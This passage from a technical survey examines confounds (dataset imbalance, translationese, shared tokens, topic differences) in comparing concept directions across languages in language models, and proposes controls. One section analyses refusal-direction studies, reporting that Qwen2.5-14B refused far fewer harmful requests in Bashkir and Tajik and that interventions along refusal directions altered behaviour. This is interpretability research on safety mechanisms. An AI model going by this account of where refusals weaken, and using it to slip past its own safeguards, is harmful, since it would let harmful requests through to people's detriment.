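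The larger problem is that the contrast set takes its harmful prompts from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023 but its harmless ones from Alpaca. The two groups differ in style and topic in the original English, and the Google Translate versions in the other 13 languages keep those differences.

The additive model shows how this raises the cosine. Suppose four independent properties, such as asking for a written text or mentioning a group of people, each occur in 80% of the harmful prompts and 30% of the harmless ones. If each property has an effect of length 1, it adds (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25 to the shared surface part, so the four together give S = 1. The table compares this case with two others. All the figures are invented.

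| How the researcher obtains the prompts | C, S, U | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| translates the same unbalanced English collections | 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| balances style and topic, then translates | 1, 0, 1 | 0.50 |
| collects prompts separately, with different imbalances in each language | 1, 0, 2 | 0.33 |

The model's concept of refusal is the same in all three cases. In the last one, the imbalances do not match, so they count as language-specific and lower the cosine instead of raising it. A researcher who compared a cosine from translated prompts with one from separately collected prompts could wrongly conclude that the model had changed.

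A different script does not remove this confound, as with the name "Cuba" in truth directions. A Thai and an English request for the same campaign share no words, but a model that understands both can represent their topic and the kind of text requested in a similar way. High cosines between English and Thai therefore rule out shared spelling as the cause, but the shared part could still represent either refusal or the difference between AdvBench and Alpaca.

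Wang and colleagues removed harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse, judging by the probability of its first word, and then drew 128 prompts at random in each language. The English and German sets therefore need not contain the same requests. Using 128 prompts reduces the effect of peculiarities in individual prompts, but not the effect of general differences between the collections. Choosing the vector by its effect on refusal makes it likely to contain something relevant to refusal, but doesn't remove the differences in style and topic from it.

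The evidence that the directions are parallel consists of diagrams and heatmaps. The heatmaps compare one language's refusal direction with another's difference vectors at every layer and template position. The cosines are highest around the layer where the researchers extracted the direction, so the similarity depends on the layer. However, differences in topic could produce the same pattern, since models often represent content most similarly across languages in their middle layers. The diagrams show arrows for the directions in each language, but according to a footnote, these are illustrative and do not run exactly between the centres of the groups.

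Cosine similarity also doesn't measure how clearly a direction separates the two groups. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English but only 0.22 for German, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.24 for Thai. Harmful and harmless prompts are harder to tell apart in these three languages, even though the directions between them are similar across languages.

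A useful control would match the harmful prompts with similar harmless ones. For example, a request to create a social media campaign that promotes body shaming could be matched with a request for one that promotes body acceptance. Topic and phrasing would then largely cancel. Another control would remove the contrast in harmfulness by using two harmful collections, such as AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and subtracting the mean of one from the mean of the other in every language. If the resulting vectors had similarly high cosines across languages, differences between datasets would be enough to explain the parallel directions.

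### What the back-translation check covers

Wang and colleagues' back-translation check measured both similarity in meaning and BLEU, a score based on matching sequences of words. Across 11 languages, BLEU ranged from 21.4 for Thai to 47.5 for Dutch. Thai and Korean scored lower than Yoruba on BLEU but higher on meaning, probably because their translations kept the meaning while the wording changed.

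The check covers only the harmful test prompts. If the translator did worse on the harmless ones, the two halves of the contrast set would differ in translation quality, and these scores would not show it. The check also omits Chinese and Japanese, which are among the most important languages for ruling out shared spelling.

Even perfect translation scores would not solve the problem with the datasets. A translation scores well if it preserves the content of the English prompt, including its topic and the kind of text it asks for, so better translations transfer more of the differences between AdvBench and Alpaca. The check is therefore useful against errors that weaken the concept and lower the cosine, but not against confounds that raise the cosine.

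### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) applied the same method to three more languages, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and included English and Yoruba for comparison. It tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken in Russia, and Tajik is closely related to Persian. All three use the Cyrillic alphabet.

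The table shows how often the model refused harmful requests, how clearly it separated harmful from harmless prompts, and how the direction compared with the English one at layer 30, where Ivanova extracted it.

| Language | Script | Harmful requests refused | Silhouette score | Direction compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 95.1% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | Cyrillic | 75.3% | 0.169 | closely aligned |
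| Yoruba | Latin | 38.5% | 0.085 | diverges |
| Bashkir | Cyrillic | 12.1% | 0.046 | cosine of about −0.01 |
| Tajik | Cyrillic | 8.0% | 0.065 | diverges |

Script does not explain this pattern. Belarusian aligns closely with English despite its different alphabet, while Yoruba diverges although it uses Latin letters. Bashkir and Tajik use the same alphabet as Belarusian but also diverge. Five languages and one model are too few to rule out a small effect of script, but it can't be the main reason directions agree.

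Shared words with Russian are not a good explanation either. In one of the prompts that Ivanova prints, the Bashkir and Tajik translations use the Russian stems for "president" and "heroin", президент and героин, while Belarusian spells them прэзідэнт and гераін. Yet Bashkir and Tajik are the languages whose directions diverge. This is only one prompt, though. Belarusian is also much closer to Russian in the rest of its vocabulary and in its grammar, so the model may understand it largely through what it has learned from Russian text.

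The pattern follows how well the model handles each language. Belarusian has the second-highest refusal rate and the second-clearest separation, and its direction is the only one aligned with the English one. Interventions using the English and Belarusian refusal directions affected the model's behaviour in most of the languages, but those using the Bashkir and Tajik directions had little reliable effect.

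Bashkir's cosine with English is about 0, even though Bashkir received the same translated prompts as Belarusian. This is evidence that the similarity depends on understanding the language, but it does not rule out that translated datasets create similarity. A model that hardly understands Bashkir cannot represent the style and topic of the prompts any better than their harmfulness, so both C and S would be small in the additive model. The Bashkir result therefore cannot be used to determine how much of the similarity in Belarusian or German comes from the concept and how much from the datasets.

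Translation quality may account for part of the divergence. Ivanova reviewed Google's translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, but is not a native speaker of any of the three languages and was least confident in the Bashkir review. Two of the three printed Bashkir prompts have a verbal noun where the English has a command, so "create a campaign" becomes roughly "creating a campaign". The Belarusian version of the same prompt is garbled and seems to ask for a campaign that shames people for their own body shaming. Belarusian is still closely aligned with English, so errors like these do not necessarily destroy the similarity.

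Poor translation alone probably does not explain the Bashkir result. If a good translation gives a cosine of 0.67, as in the additive model with C + S = 2 and U = 1, a poor one would have to shrink the shared part to about 4% of its length to lower the cosine to 0.05. The printed Bashkir prompts keep too much of their content for that to be likely. The model's limited knowledge of Bashkir is a more plausible main cause, though translation errors may add to it.

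The Bashkir direction is most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25, so a comparison at layer 30 understates both similarities. Ivanova concludes that the model does represent a signal related to refusal in these languages, but at a different depth. This is possible, but the highest cosine across many layers and five token positions will usually be larger than a typical one, even for noisy vectors. Computing each direction twice, from separate halves of the prompts, would show whether the peaks are reliable.

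Filtering the harmful prompts could also have made the Bashkir and Tajik directions noisy. Wang and colleagues kept only harmful prompts that the model was likely to refuse. If Ivanova did the same, few Bashkir or Tajik prompts would have qualified, and those that did may be unusual, for example because they contain more Russian words.

To help separate poor translation from poor understanding, native speakers could correct the Bashkir prompts, and the model could then translate them into English. If its translations lost the difference between harmful and harmless requests, the low cosine would mainly reflect the model's poor understanding of Bashkir. If they kept it, the model would probably represent that difference in another direction or at another layer for Bashkir prompts.

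## Translated text against text written in the language

The garbled Belarusian prompt in the refusal data contains an error that any native speaker would notice. Translationese is subtler and occurs in correct translations too. The linguist Martin Gellerstam described it in a 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English. Translators tend to use simpler words and sentences than other writers, to state what the original only implies, and to keep to a conventional style. They also carry over constructions from the source language. For example, a translator may render "a silly thing happened" as "en fånig sak hände", using the Swedish word for "thing", but Swedes would usually write "något fånigt hände" ("something silly happened"). The literal version is understandable, but such constructions are more common in translations than in original Swedish text.

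*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) contains 600 English subtitle sentences with translations by GPT-5 and an older system, OPUS-MT. Native speakers added a more idiomatic version of each. In one scene, a character comforts someone with "Poor little thing", which was machine-translated as "Stackars lilla sak". "Sak" refers only to objects, so the translation could sound rude. The idiomatic version is "Din stackare", roughly "you poor one".

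GPT-5 produced fewer such problems than OPUS-MT, and the annotators judged its translation as good as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in 6%. These shares do not measure how common translationese is in general, because the annotators picked sentences in which OPUS-MT had produced it. Kunz and colleagues also tested smaller Swedish and multilingual language models, which often gave the translated-sounding version a higher probability than the idiomatic one, even without the English sentence in the prompt. Text that a model writes directly in Swedish may therefore also contain translationese.

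### Recognising translations

Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained a separate classifier for each of five languages to distinguish native-authored from translated text. The classifiers used features such as the frequency of individual function words (such as articles and prepositions), sequences of parts of speech, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Humans wrote or translated all the training texts, which were passages of about 2,000 tokens from the European Parliament for German, Spanish, Greek and English, and ten-sentence passages from Wikipedia for Pashto. A second test used only speeches by confirmed native speakers, which were available in three languages.

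| Language | Accuracy, main data | Accuracy, confirmed native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| German | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 99.8% | 88.5% |
| English | 99.4% | 94.2% |
| Greek | 99.95% | – |
| Pashto | 87.5% | – |

The German and Spanish training sets for the second test were less than half the size of those in the main data, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. The English set was the same size in both, so some of the almost perfect accuracy on the main data probably came from differences other than translation. Pashto is the hardest case to interpret because some of the Wikipedia articles treated as native text may be translations.

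The classifiers were not trained on machine translation, but they also recognised translations by two large language models, Gemini and Llama. They flagged 92 to 100% of these texts in the four European languages and 78 to 83% in Pashto. So a better translator does not necessarily remove the signs of translation from a translated contrast set.

Valentini and colleagues then asked the models to write directly in each language. The classifier flagged 60% of Gemini's German texts and 57% of its Spanish texts as translated, compared with 38% and 35% for Llama. The models may translate internally from English, or they may imitate translated text in their training data. Either way, the sentences GPT-4o wrote for Schut and colleagues' topic vectors and those GPT-5.4-mini wrote for the negation directions cannot fully replace text written by native speakers.

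Native speakers do not reliably catch these traces. A German annotator flagged none of the Gemini sentences, although the classifier had flagged most of the Gemini texts. The comparison is rough because the annotator read single sentences, the sample had only 60 sentences per language, and the annotators were the researchers themselves. Still, the annotators' explanations mostly concerned unusual words, whereas the classifier relied heavily on frequencies. Frequent use of "auch" (also) was one of its strongest signs of native German, but a single sentence without it doesn't look odd. Checks like those on the Serbian paraphrases can therefore remove errors and unnatural phrases but leave statistical differences.

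### Traces of the source language

Translationese also depends on the language of the original. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) trained small language models on English text that Gemma-3-27B had translated from web pages in 24 languages, with one source language per model, and measured each model's perplexity on the translations from the other languages. Perplexity tended to be lower when the two source languages had similar syntax. The correlation between syntactic similarity and perplexity was −0.25 across 322 language pairs for models trained on 100 MB of text and −0.23 across 226 pairs for models trained on 1 GB.

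These correlations are weak, since syntactic similarity accounts for only 5 or 6% of the variation. Content may also explain some of the variation, because web pages in different languages cover different subjects. The translations from Telugu contained 45,654 names of people, compared with 24,694 in a sample of native English. Models trained on translations from the neighbouring languages Kannada and Tamil did better on the Telugu text, possibly because they had seen the same names.

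A grammar test depends less on names. Kunz tested the models on pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often they assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Among the models trained on 1 GB, the one trained on translations from Swedish was right 74.4% of the time, and the one trained on translations from Javanese 69.0%. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with the source language's syntactic similarity to English, but the rank correlation was only 0.32, so a few languages may account for much of the effect.

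All these translations were into English, but researchers who compare concept directions usually translate from English into other languages. Their translated texts therefore share a source language, and any traces it leaves could appear in all of them.

### Translation or topic

A classifier that separates translations from originals may rely partly on the topics of the texts. In European Parliament speeches, for example, German speakers mention German places more often, while German translations of Spanish speeches more often mention Spanish places. In *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) measured how much such topic differences could help a classifier on 42,000 German paragraphs, half of them translated from Spanish.

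They first grouped the paragraphs by topic, without using the labels "original" and "translation". For each topic, they calculated the share of paragraphs in its more common class:

alignment = max(originals, translations) / all paragraphs in the topic

A topic with 150 translations and 50 originals has an alignment of 0.75. The average over all topics, weighted by size, was 0.62 with 207 topics. Borah and colleagues call this value the "topic floor" and recommend it as a baseline in place of 0.50, in the same role as the surface floor for a probe. Chance accounts for a small part of it, because random groups are rarely split exactly in half. With 207 equal random groups of about 200 paragraphs, the expected value would be 0.5 + 1 / √(2π × 200) = 0.53.

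The topic floor does not show that a classifier uses topic. To test whether the classifier relied on names, the researchers replaced people, places and organisations with general labels and retrained it. Its accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.89. This drop may understate the contribution of names, since the tool that detected them found only 42% of the names in a hand-labelled sample. When the researchers replaced every word with its part of speech, a classifier still reached 0.78. Grammar alone therefore distinguishes translations from originals fairly well, and topic explains at most part of the result.

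### Holding the content fixed

Round-trip translation is a more direct control. One translator puts an English sentence into German, and another translates the German back into English. The original and the round-trip version have the same content, so they can't be told apart by topic.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation*, trained two simple classifiers on such pairs of news sentences. The classifier given each sentence's words identified the round-trip version 58% of the time, while the one given only its topics was right 52% of the time, close to chance. The topic classifier reached 64% when the researchers instead compared English originals with translations of different, originally German sentences. Differences in content are therefore an important part of what distinguishes originals from translations in ordinary data.

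The 58% accuracy is well below the accuracies above 90%, but it applies to single sentences. Weak traces can become clear over a long passage. If a classifier judged 81 sentences independently, with 58% accuracy on each, the majority of its judgments would be right about 93% of the time. Difference-in-means can also make weak traces clear because it averages over many texts. Averaging reduces random variation but keeps a small shift that affects every translated text.

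The shift is also visible in the activations. In *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts*, Dutta Chowdhury, Jalota and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers on sentence vectors from older multilingual models, without changing the models. The classifiers distinguished originals from translations with 79 to 86% accuracy when they used multilingual BERT vectors averaged over all tokens. Accuracy was 73 to 79% with vectors from a single special token, so the read-out position affects how much translationese a vector contains.

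The researchers then removed the information by training a classifier, removing the direction it used from the activations, and repeating this until a new classifier did no better than chance. To see whether the removal helped with another task, they trained a model to predict whether one English sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the original test sentences was 63.5% after training on round-trip text and 65.6% after training on original text. Removing the translation directions raised the accuracy after round-trip training from 63.5% to 64.9%.

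These directions are the closest existing equivalent to a translationese direction. But the originals and translations in the European Parliament data are different speeches, so the directions may also reflect differences in topic and place names.

### How translationese enters a concept direction

Translation follows the same cancellation rule as any other surface feature. Its average effect w enters the direction in proportion to p₊ − p₋, where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of translated texts among those with and without the concept. An interaction m between translation and the concept can also add to the direction.

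The most direct problem arises when a researcher translates one half of the contrast set and collects the other half from text written in the language, such as translated harmful requests and harmless questions from a German forum. Then p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, so the direction contains the whole effect w. As a hypothetical example, suppose the concept and the language-specific part each have squared length 1, and translation adds the same vector of squared length 0.5 in German and Thai.

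| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| German and Thai, both halves native-authored | 1 / 2 = 0.50 |
| German and Thai, only the harmful half translated | 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60 |
| English original and German, only the German harmful half translated | 1 / √(2 × 2.5) = 0.45 |

One mistake thus makes the translated languages look more like each other and less like English, which a researcher could misread as evidence that the model treats English separately.

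Even if both halves of a contrast set are translations, the translator may change them in different ways. One English sentence in the Swedish dataset, "We're talking murder, here", became "Vi pratar om mord" in both machine translations. According to Kunz and colleagues, the verb "pratar" makes the crime sound less serious than "talar" would. If a translator regularly chooses milder or more casual words for serious statements, those words weaken the concept and make one half of the set more casual. A translator with the same habit in every language would add a similar component to each language's direction.

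Careful human translation can also create an imbalance. TruthfulQA is an English benchmark of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, had it professionally translated into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. One question asks what "coma" originally stood for, although the word is not an acronym. The translators kept the invented English phrase "Cessation Of Motor Activity" in the answers and added a translation in brackets. In a contrast set of true and false answers, such English phrases would occur mainly in the false half, in all four languages. Few questions are like this, so the effect on a direction computed from the whole dataset would probably be small.

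Literal translation can also make directions more similar by carrying an English expression of the concept into every language. For example, a contrast set for sympathy might pair "Poor little thing" with a neutral remark. Literal translations into Swedish, Thai and Arabic would all contain a word for "thing", whereas native speakers might express sympathy without one. Each sympathy direction could then include a component for things, even though the languages use different scripts. This component would raise the cosine similarity between any two of these directions, and between each of them and the English direction.

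Translationese cancels when it affects both halves equally, that is, when p₊ = p₋ and m = 0. This is most likely when the same system translates both halves and the texts in each pair are nearly identical apart from the concept. For instance, English word order would usually leave similar traces in a sentence and its negation. Google Translate processed both halves of the refusal data, so the general effect of translation should mostly cancel, unless one half contains more language that is hard to translate. Function vectors have no second half to subtract, so translationese can remain in them even when every text is a translation.

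### What parallel data controls

Despite these problems, translation has a considerable advantage: it keeps the content the same across languages. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) relies on this to isolate the part of an activation that represents a language. It computes the mean activation v(l) over the same set of texts in each language l, and averages these means over all languages to estimate the common content c. Subtracting the content then leaves

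r(l) = v(l) − c

If the Spanish texts were mostly about football and the Finnish ones about forestry, r(l) would reflect those topics as well as the language. Parallel texts cover the same topics, so the topics largely cancel. They help concept directions in a similar way, because the examples have the same content in each language.

Translation is also cheap, and for some purposes it makes little difference whether a person or a machine does it. Calvo Figueras and colleagues evaluated six chat models on the professional translation of TruthfulQA and on one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using another language model to judge whether the answers were true. The table gives the average percentage of true answers.

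| Translation | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| professional | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.3 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 56.1 |

The differences are at most one percentage point and not statistically significant. Machine translation therefore seems good enough to estimate how truthful a model is in these languages. But on average, about 100 answers, roughly one in eight, received a different verdict in the two versions. The researchers found no pattern in these changes, which apparently cancelled out in the averages. Such random changes would mainly add noise to a concept direction.

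Both versions are translations of the same English questions, so the result does not show that translated text works as well as native-authored text. The translators deliberately kept the original cultural context, and many questions concern the United States, such as one about what it is illegal to do to a flag there. An earlier analysis classified 529 of the 817 questions as dependent on time or context. A native-authored Basque benchmark would cover other misconceptions, and its scores could differ from those in both rows of the table. Calvo Figueras and colleagues caution that some languages may lack a translation system as good as theirs, and that their finding may not extend to more complex texts.

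### What native-authored data costs

Text written originally in each language has no traces of translation, but the topics no longer match. When Shen and colleagues applied topic classifiers to 20,000 Wikipedia articles each in English and Chinese, the English sample had more articles on entertainment and religion. They also translated texts from two languages into English and measured how similar their topics were. The score is the average similarity between texts from different languages divided by the average similarity within each language. It is 1 if the topics match and 0 if they have nothing in common.

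For social media posts, the score with English was 0.81 for German, 0.71 for Finnish, Russian and Chinese, 0.64 for Nepali and 0.61 for Japanese. In the round-trip experiment, topics alone hardly distinguished originals from their round-trip versions, which suggests that translationese has little effect on this measure.

Topic differences between native-authored texts tend to be larger for the distant languages that researchers choose to avoid shared spelling. A low cosine similarity between directions computed from such English and Japanese texts could therefore reflect the difference in topics. Balancing topics within each language would reduce the problem, but it requires more texts and reliable topic labels.

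Native speakers also have to find or write the examples and decide whether they contain the concept. Speakers of different languages may draw its boundaries differently, for instance between blunt advice and an insult. This can make the comparison more realistic, because the concept itself may differ between languages, but it also makes a low cosine harder to interpret. A translated dataset avoids this ambiguity by imposing the English labels on every language.

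### Grammatical concepts from treebanks

For grammar, annotated text already exists in many languages, so researchers do not have to translate a single English dataset into each one. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used treebanks (sentences annotated with the grammatical properties of each word) in 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a project with a common annotation scheme. They do not report in the main text whether all the sentences were first written in their own language, so some may be translations.

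For each language and each concept, such as tense, number or gender, they trained a probe on the middle-layer activations of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They decomposed the activations into SAE features and estimated how much each one influenced the probe. Then they compared the 32 most influential features across languages. The Jaccard similarity was up to 50%. For example, two languages that share 21 of their 32 features have a similarity of 21 / 43 = 0.49. One Llama feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

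When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the average accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%. Removing only the quarter of these features shared by the most languages lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for most of the effect. The researchers trained the SAE mainly on English text, which may favour features that English uses.

Sentence length could be a surface confound. The researchers summed the activations of all the tokens in a sentence instead of averaging them, so longer sentences usually produce larger vectors. Longer sentences are also more likely to contain a plural noun or a past-tense verb. Probes that detected sentence length instead of grammar could therefore rely on the same features in every language. But probes for different concepts would then rely on the same features too, and the average overlap between the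 multilingual features of different concepts was only 13.9%, so length is unlikely to be the main explanation. Some pairs overlapped much more, such as singular number and masculine gender at 40.6%, perhaps because many languages mark both with one ending.

The researchers also changed single features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, but for some concepts changing one feature was not enough. The test sentences were adapted and translated from an English dataset, and further examples came from professionally translated texts. Only the treebank evidence for shared grammar is therefore independent of a common English source.

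Native-authored data also suits grammatical concepts better than most others. Plural nouns occur in sentences about both football and forestry, so topics need not match exactly across languages. Harmful requests are much more closely tied to particular topics, and no comparable collection of texts exists for them in 23 languages.

### Comparing the same direction from both kinds of text

There seems to be no published study that computes the same concept direction from translated and native-authored contrast sets and compares the results. Round-trip translation would make this possible without changing the content. The emotion posts in *BRIGHTER*, which people wrote in their own languages, would be suitable material. For anger in German, the experiment could have four steps:

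1. Take German posts that express anger (N₊) and posts that do not (N₋), balanced by topic.
2. Translate all the posts into English and back into German, giving R₊ and R₋.
3. Compute the anger direction from the original posts, d_N = μ(N₊) − μ(N₋), and from the round-trip posts, d_R = μ(R₊) − μ(R₋), where μ is the mean activation.
4. Compute the effect of translation on each half, t₊ = μ(R₊) − μ(N₊) and t₋ = μ(R₋) − μ(N₋), and average the two to obtain a translationese direction t.

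Rearranging the terms gives

d_R = d_N + (t₊ − t₋)

If translation changes angry and calm posts in the same way, t₊ and t₋ are equal and the two anger directions are identical. If the translator softens anger, t₊ points partly against d_N, and the direction from the translated posts becomes shorter.

If the cosine between t and d_N is near 0, translating only one half would add a component unrelated to anger. If it is negative, translated posts would score lower on an anger probe, even if their content is the same.

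Repeating the experiment in Thai would show whether translation also makes the directions more similar across languages. The researcher would compute the German–Thai cosine twice, once with directions from the original posts and once with directions from the round-trip posts. If the cosine is higher for the round-trip posts, translation has contributed to the similarity. The cosine between the German and Thai translationese directions would show whether translation has a similar effect in both languages.

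Round-trip translation changes the wording and adds translationese. Having native speakers paraphrase some of the posts without translating them would help to separate the two. Using Japanese instead of English as the intermediate language would show whether the effect depends on English. Splitting the posts into random halves would again measure the noise.

Round-trip posts still cover topics German speakers chose, but they have been translated twice. An English dataset translated into German has English topics and has been translated only once. The researcher should therefore compute a third anger direction from a translated English set with the same labels. If this direction differs much more from d_N than d_R does, the choice of examples probably matters more than the traces of translation.

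## What each control rules out

Comparing original posts with their round-trip translations isolates the effect of translation but leaves names, topics and prompt templates unchanged. Most other controls are just as narrow. The table shows how nine controls affect five confounds that can raise the cosine similarity between concept directions from two languages. "Excluded" means that the confound cannot raise the similarity if the control is used carefully, "reduced" means that some of its effect remains, and "untouched" means that the control does not affect it.

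| Control | Shared word forms | Digits and punctuation | Topics and entities | Prompt template | Traces of translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| script-disjoint pair | reduced | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| one language in two scripts | excluded | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| excluding shared tokens | excluded | excluded | untouched | untouched | untouched |
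| balancing names | reduced | untouched | reduced | untouched | untouched |
| varying the template | untouched | untouched | untouched | reduced | untouched |
| native-authored data | untouched | untouched | reduced | untouched | excluded |
| surface floor | reduced | reduced | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| intervention | reduced | reduced | reduced | untouched | reduced |
| training without overlap | excluded | excluded | untouched | reduced | untouched |

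These entries are judgments, and some depend on how a researcher applies the control. A surface floor and an intervention don't change the direction and only limit how much of a result a confound can explain. Excluding shared tokens works only if the researcher removes them from the texts, because activations at later tokens carry information from a shared name even when the average omits the activation at the name itself.

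Seven of the nine controls address shared word forms and only two address the template, so a study can control carefully for spelling and still measure the prompt format.

The comparison of native-authored with translated contrast sets, described above as missing, has been made for one concept, sentiment. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) computed directions in Hausa and Yoruba from pairs of messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed. ("Fertility" is the average number of tokens per word.) Native authors wrote one set without seeing any English. Two other sets were human and machine translations of English pairs, and a fourth was the native set machine-translated into English and back. Across 15 combinations of model, language and read-out, the median cosine with the native direction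 was 0.34 for the human translations, 0.40 for the machine translations and 0.76 for the round-trip text. Only the round-trip text kept the native authors' content, so the choice of examples seems to affect the direction more than traces of translation do.

### Where the experiments agree and differ

In most experiments with capable models, cross-lingual similarity remains after researchers remove shared spelling. For example, Aya-101 matched about 40% of Japanese nouns to their English counterparts, activations from a German word made Llama-2 write the Chinese word with the same meaning, and English negation directions worked on Chinese sentences.

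Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, found the same for grammar in 15 languages and four models. In one language, they learned a direction that controls, for example, whether a model continues with "is" or "are" after "The man near the cabinet" or "The men near the cabinet". They then swapped the activations along this direction between two sentences in another language. The swap affected the model's grammar in that language more than their controls did, even when the two languages used different scripts. The direction also worked with words that had not appeared in training, which makes it less likely that it encoded only particular words and their translations. This was a concern because the sentences came from templates that match closely across languages.

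The experimental results differ most on training. Giving each language its own tokens lowered XNLI scores by about a point for BERT-style models, but by more than 30 points in Spanish and German for the next-token models of Kallini and colleagues. The results of the Serbian and Hindi studies of script also seem to conflict, but those studies compared different sets of features.

Studies also disagree about how closely transfer follows token overlap. Qi and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between overlap and the consistency of factual answers. In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on eight languages written in their usual scripts, in Latin letters, or in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which represents sounds. IPA gave Hindi and Urdu their highest token overlap, well above romanization. Yet on sentence inference,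 the largest romanized model scored 79.0 in Hindi and 73.2 in Urdu, slightly more than the IPA model's 78.8 and 72.1. The model trained on the usual scripts scored 76.6 and 71.4.

The correlation compares different languages, which also differ in relatedness and training data. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the written form of the same languages, but the same words took 50 billion tokens in the usual scripts and 33 billion in the other forms, so shorter sequences may explain part of the gain.

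### What a script-disjoint pair still shares

English and Chinese sentences about a phone can both contain "iPhone", "5G" and "2026". Some Chinese words also include Latin letters, such as 卡拉OK (karaoke) and T恤 (T-shirt). Before comparing how strongly a model favours Hindi, Spanish or English words, *Neural FOXP2* (2026) removes tokens like these, including digits, punctuation, common acronyms, fragments of web addresses and pieces of frequent names such as Google and COVID.

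How much punctuation two languages share depends on the pair. Chinese has its own full stop (。) and a wider comma (，), while Hindi ends sentences with a vertical stroke (।) but uses the same comma and question mark as English. Emoji and the template tokens around a prompt are the same in every language. Some tokenizers also break rare characters into bytes, the units computers use to store text. Hindi and Thai letters begin with the same byte, so they can share a token although they look nothing alike.

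Loanwords such as the Hindi डॉक्टर (doctor) share no tokens with the English word, but they could still add surface similarity through the internal romanized forms that Gurgurov and colleagues observed.

Chinese and Japanese share many characters, so they are not a script-disjoint pair even though Japanese also uses two syllabic scripts. For example, 大学 means "university" in both languages. Some shared words have different meanings, such as 大家, which means "everyone" in Chinese and usually "landlord" in Japanese. Other words are written differently because of character simplification, such as 经济 and 経済 (economy), so the overlap also depends on whether the Chinese text uses simplified or traditional characters.

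Hindi and Urdu are nearly the same in everyday speech, but Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu a form of the Arabic script, and Zhang and colleagues measured almost no token overlap between them. A high cosine between Hindi and Urdu directions therefore can't come from shared spelling in the contrast sets. It could still reflect how closely related the languages are, and it would be weak evidence about whether the model also shares the concept with Chinese. Speakers of both languages also type in Latin letters online, which may have helped models connect the two during training.

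### Measuring token overlap in a contrast set

Overlap between whole languages says little about a particular direction. A more useful measure compares the texts in each half of the contrast set, using the model's own tokenizer. Let p⁺_A(v) be the share of texts with the concept in language A that contain token v, and p⁻_A(v) the same share among texts without it. The overlap of the two positive halves is then a weighted Jaccard similarity:

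J⁺ = Σ min(p⁺_A(v), p⁺_B(v)) / Σ max(p⁺_A(v), p⁺_B(v))

The sums run over all tokens, and J⁻ is the same measure for the negative halves. Zhang and colleagues used a similar measure for whole languages, with corrections for rare tokens, punctuation and text that switches between languages. A contrast set needs no correction for punctuation or foreign words, because both are among the confounds to measure.

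By the cancellation rule, the expected contribution of shared tokens is

I = Σ (p⁺_A(v) − p⁻_A(v)) (p⁺_B(v) − p⁻_B(v))

The following shares are illustrative.

| Token | English, pleased | English, annoyed | German, pleased | German, annoyed | Contribution to I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Berlin" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| "super" | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.06 |

Counting only these two tokens, J⁺ is 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 and J⁻ is 1. Most of this overlap comes from "Berlin", which cancels in the subtraction, while the rarer "super" stays in both directions. J⁺ and J⁻ are still useful because a token that occurs equally often in both halves can interact with the concept, and I does not measure that interaction.

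In the additive model, the shared surface part S would equal I if every token had an independent effect of length 1. For the truth directions whose false statements all name Cuba, I is also 1.25. Real tokens differ in their effects, so I is better for ranking contrast sets than for predicting a cosine.

### Comparing pairs with different amounts of overlap

English and German may have a higher cosine than English and Chinese because they share a script or because they are more closely related. Boguraev and colleagues found that token overlap, grammatical similarity and the share of cognates all rise together across language pairs, and they did not have enough data to separate the effects.

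Language relatedness can affect how similar concept directions are, even when the script is the same. Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa all use Latin letters, but only Yoruba and Igbo belong to the same language family. According to *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026), directions that contrast African with Western content were more similar between Yoruba and Igbo than between either of them and Hausa, on average, in 11 of 12 layers. Translation and content effects could also explain this difference. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that vectors that make a model write in a particular language cluster into Romance, Germanic and Slavic groups.

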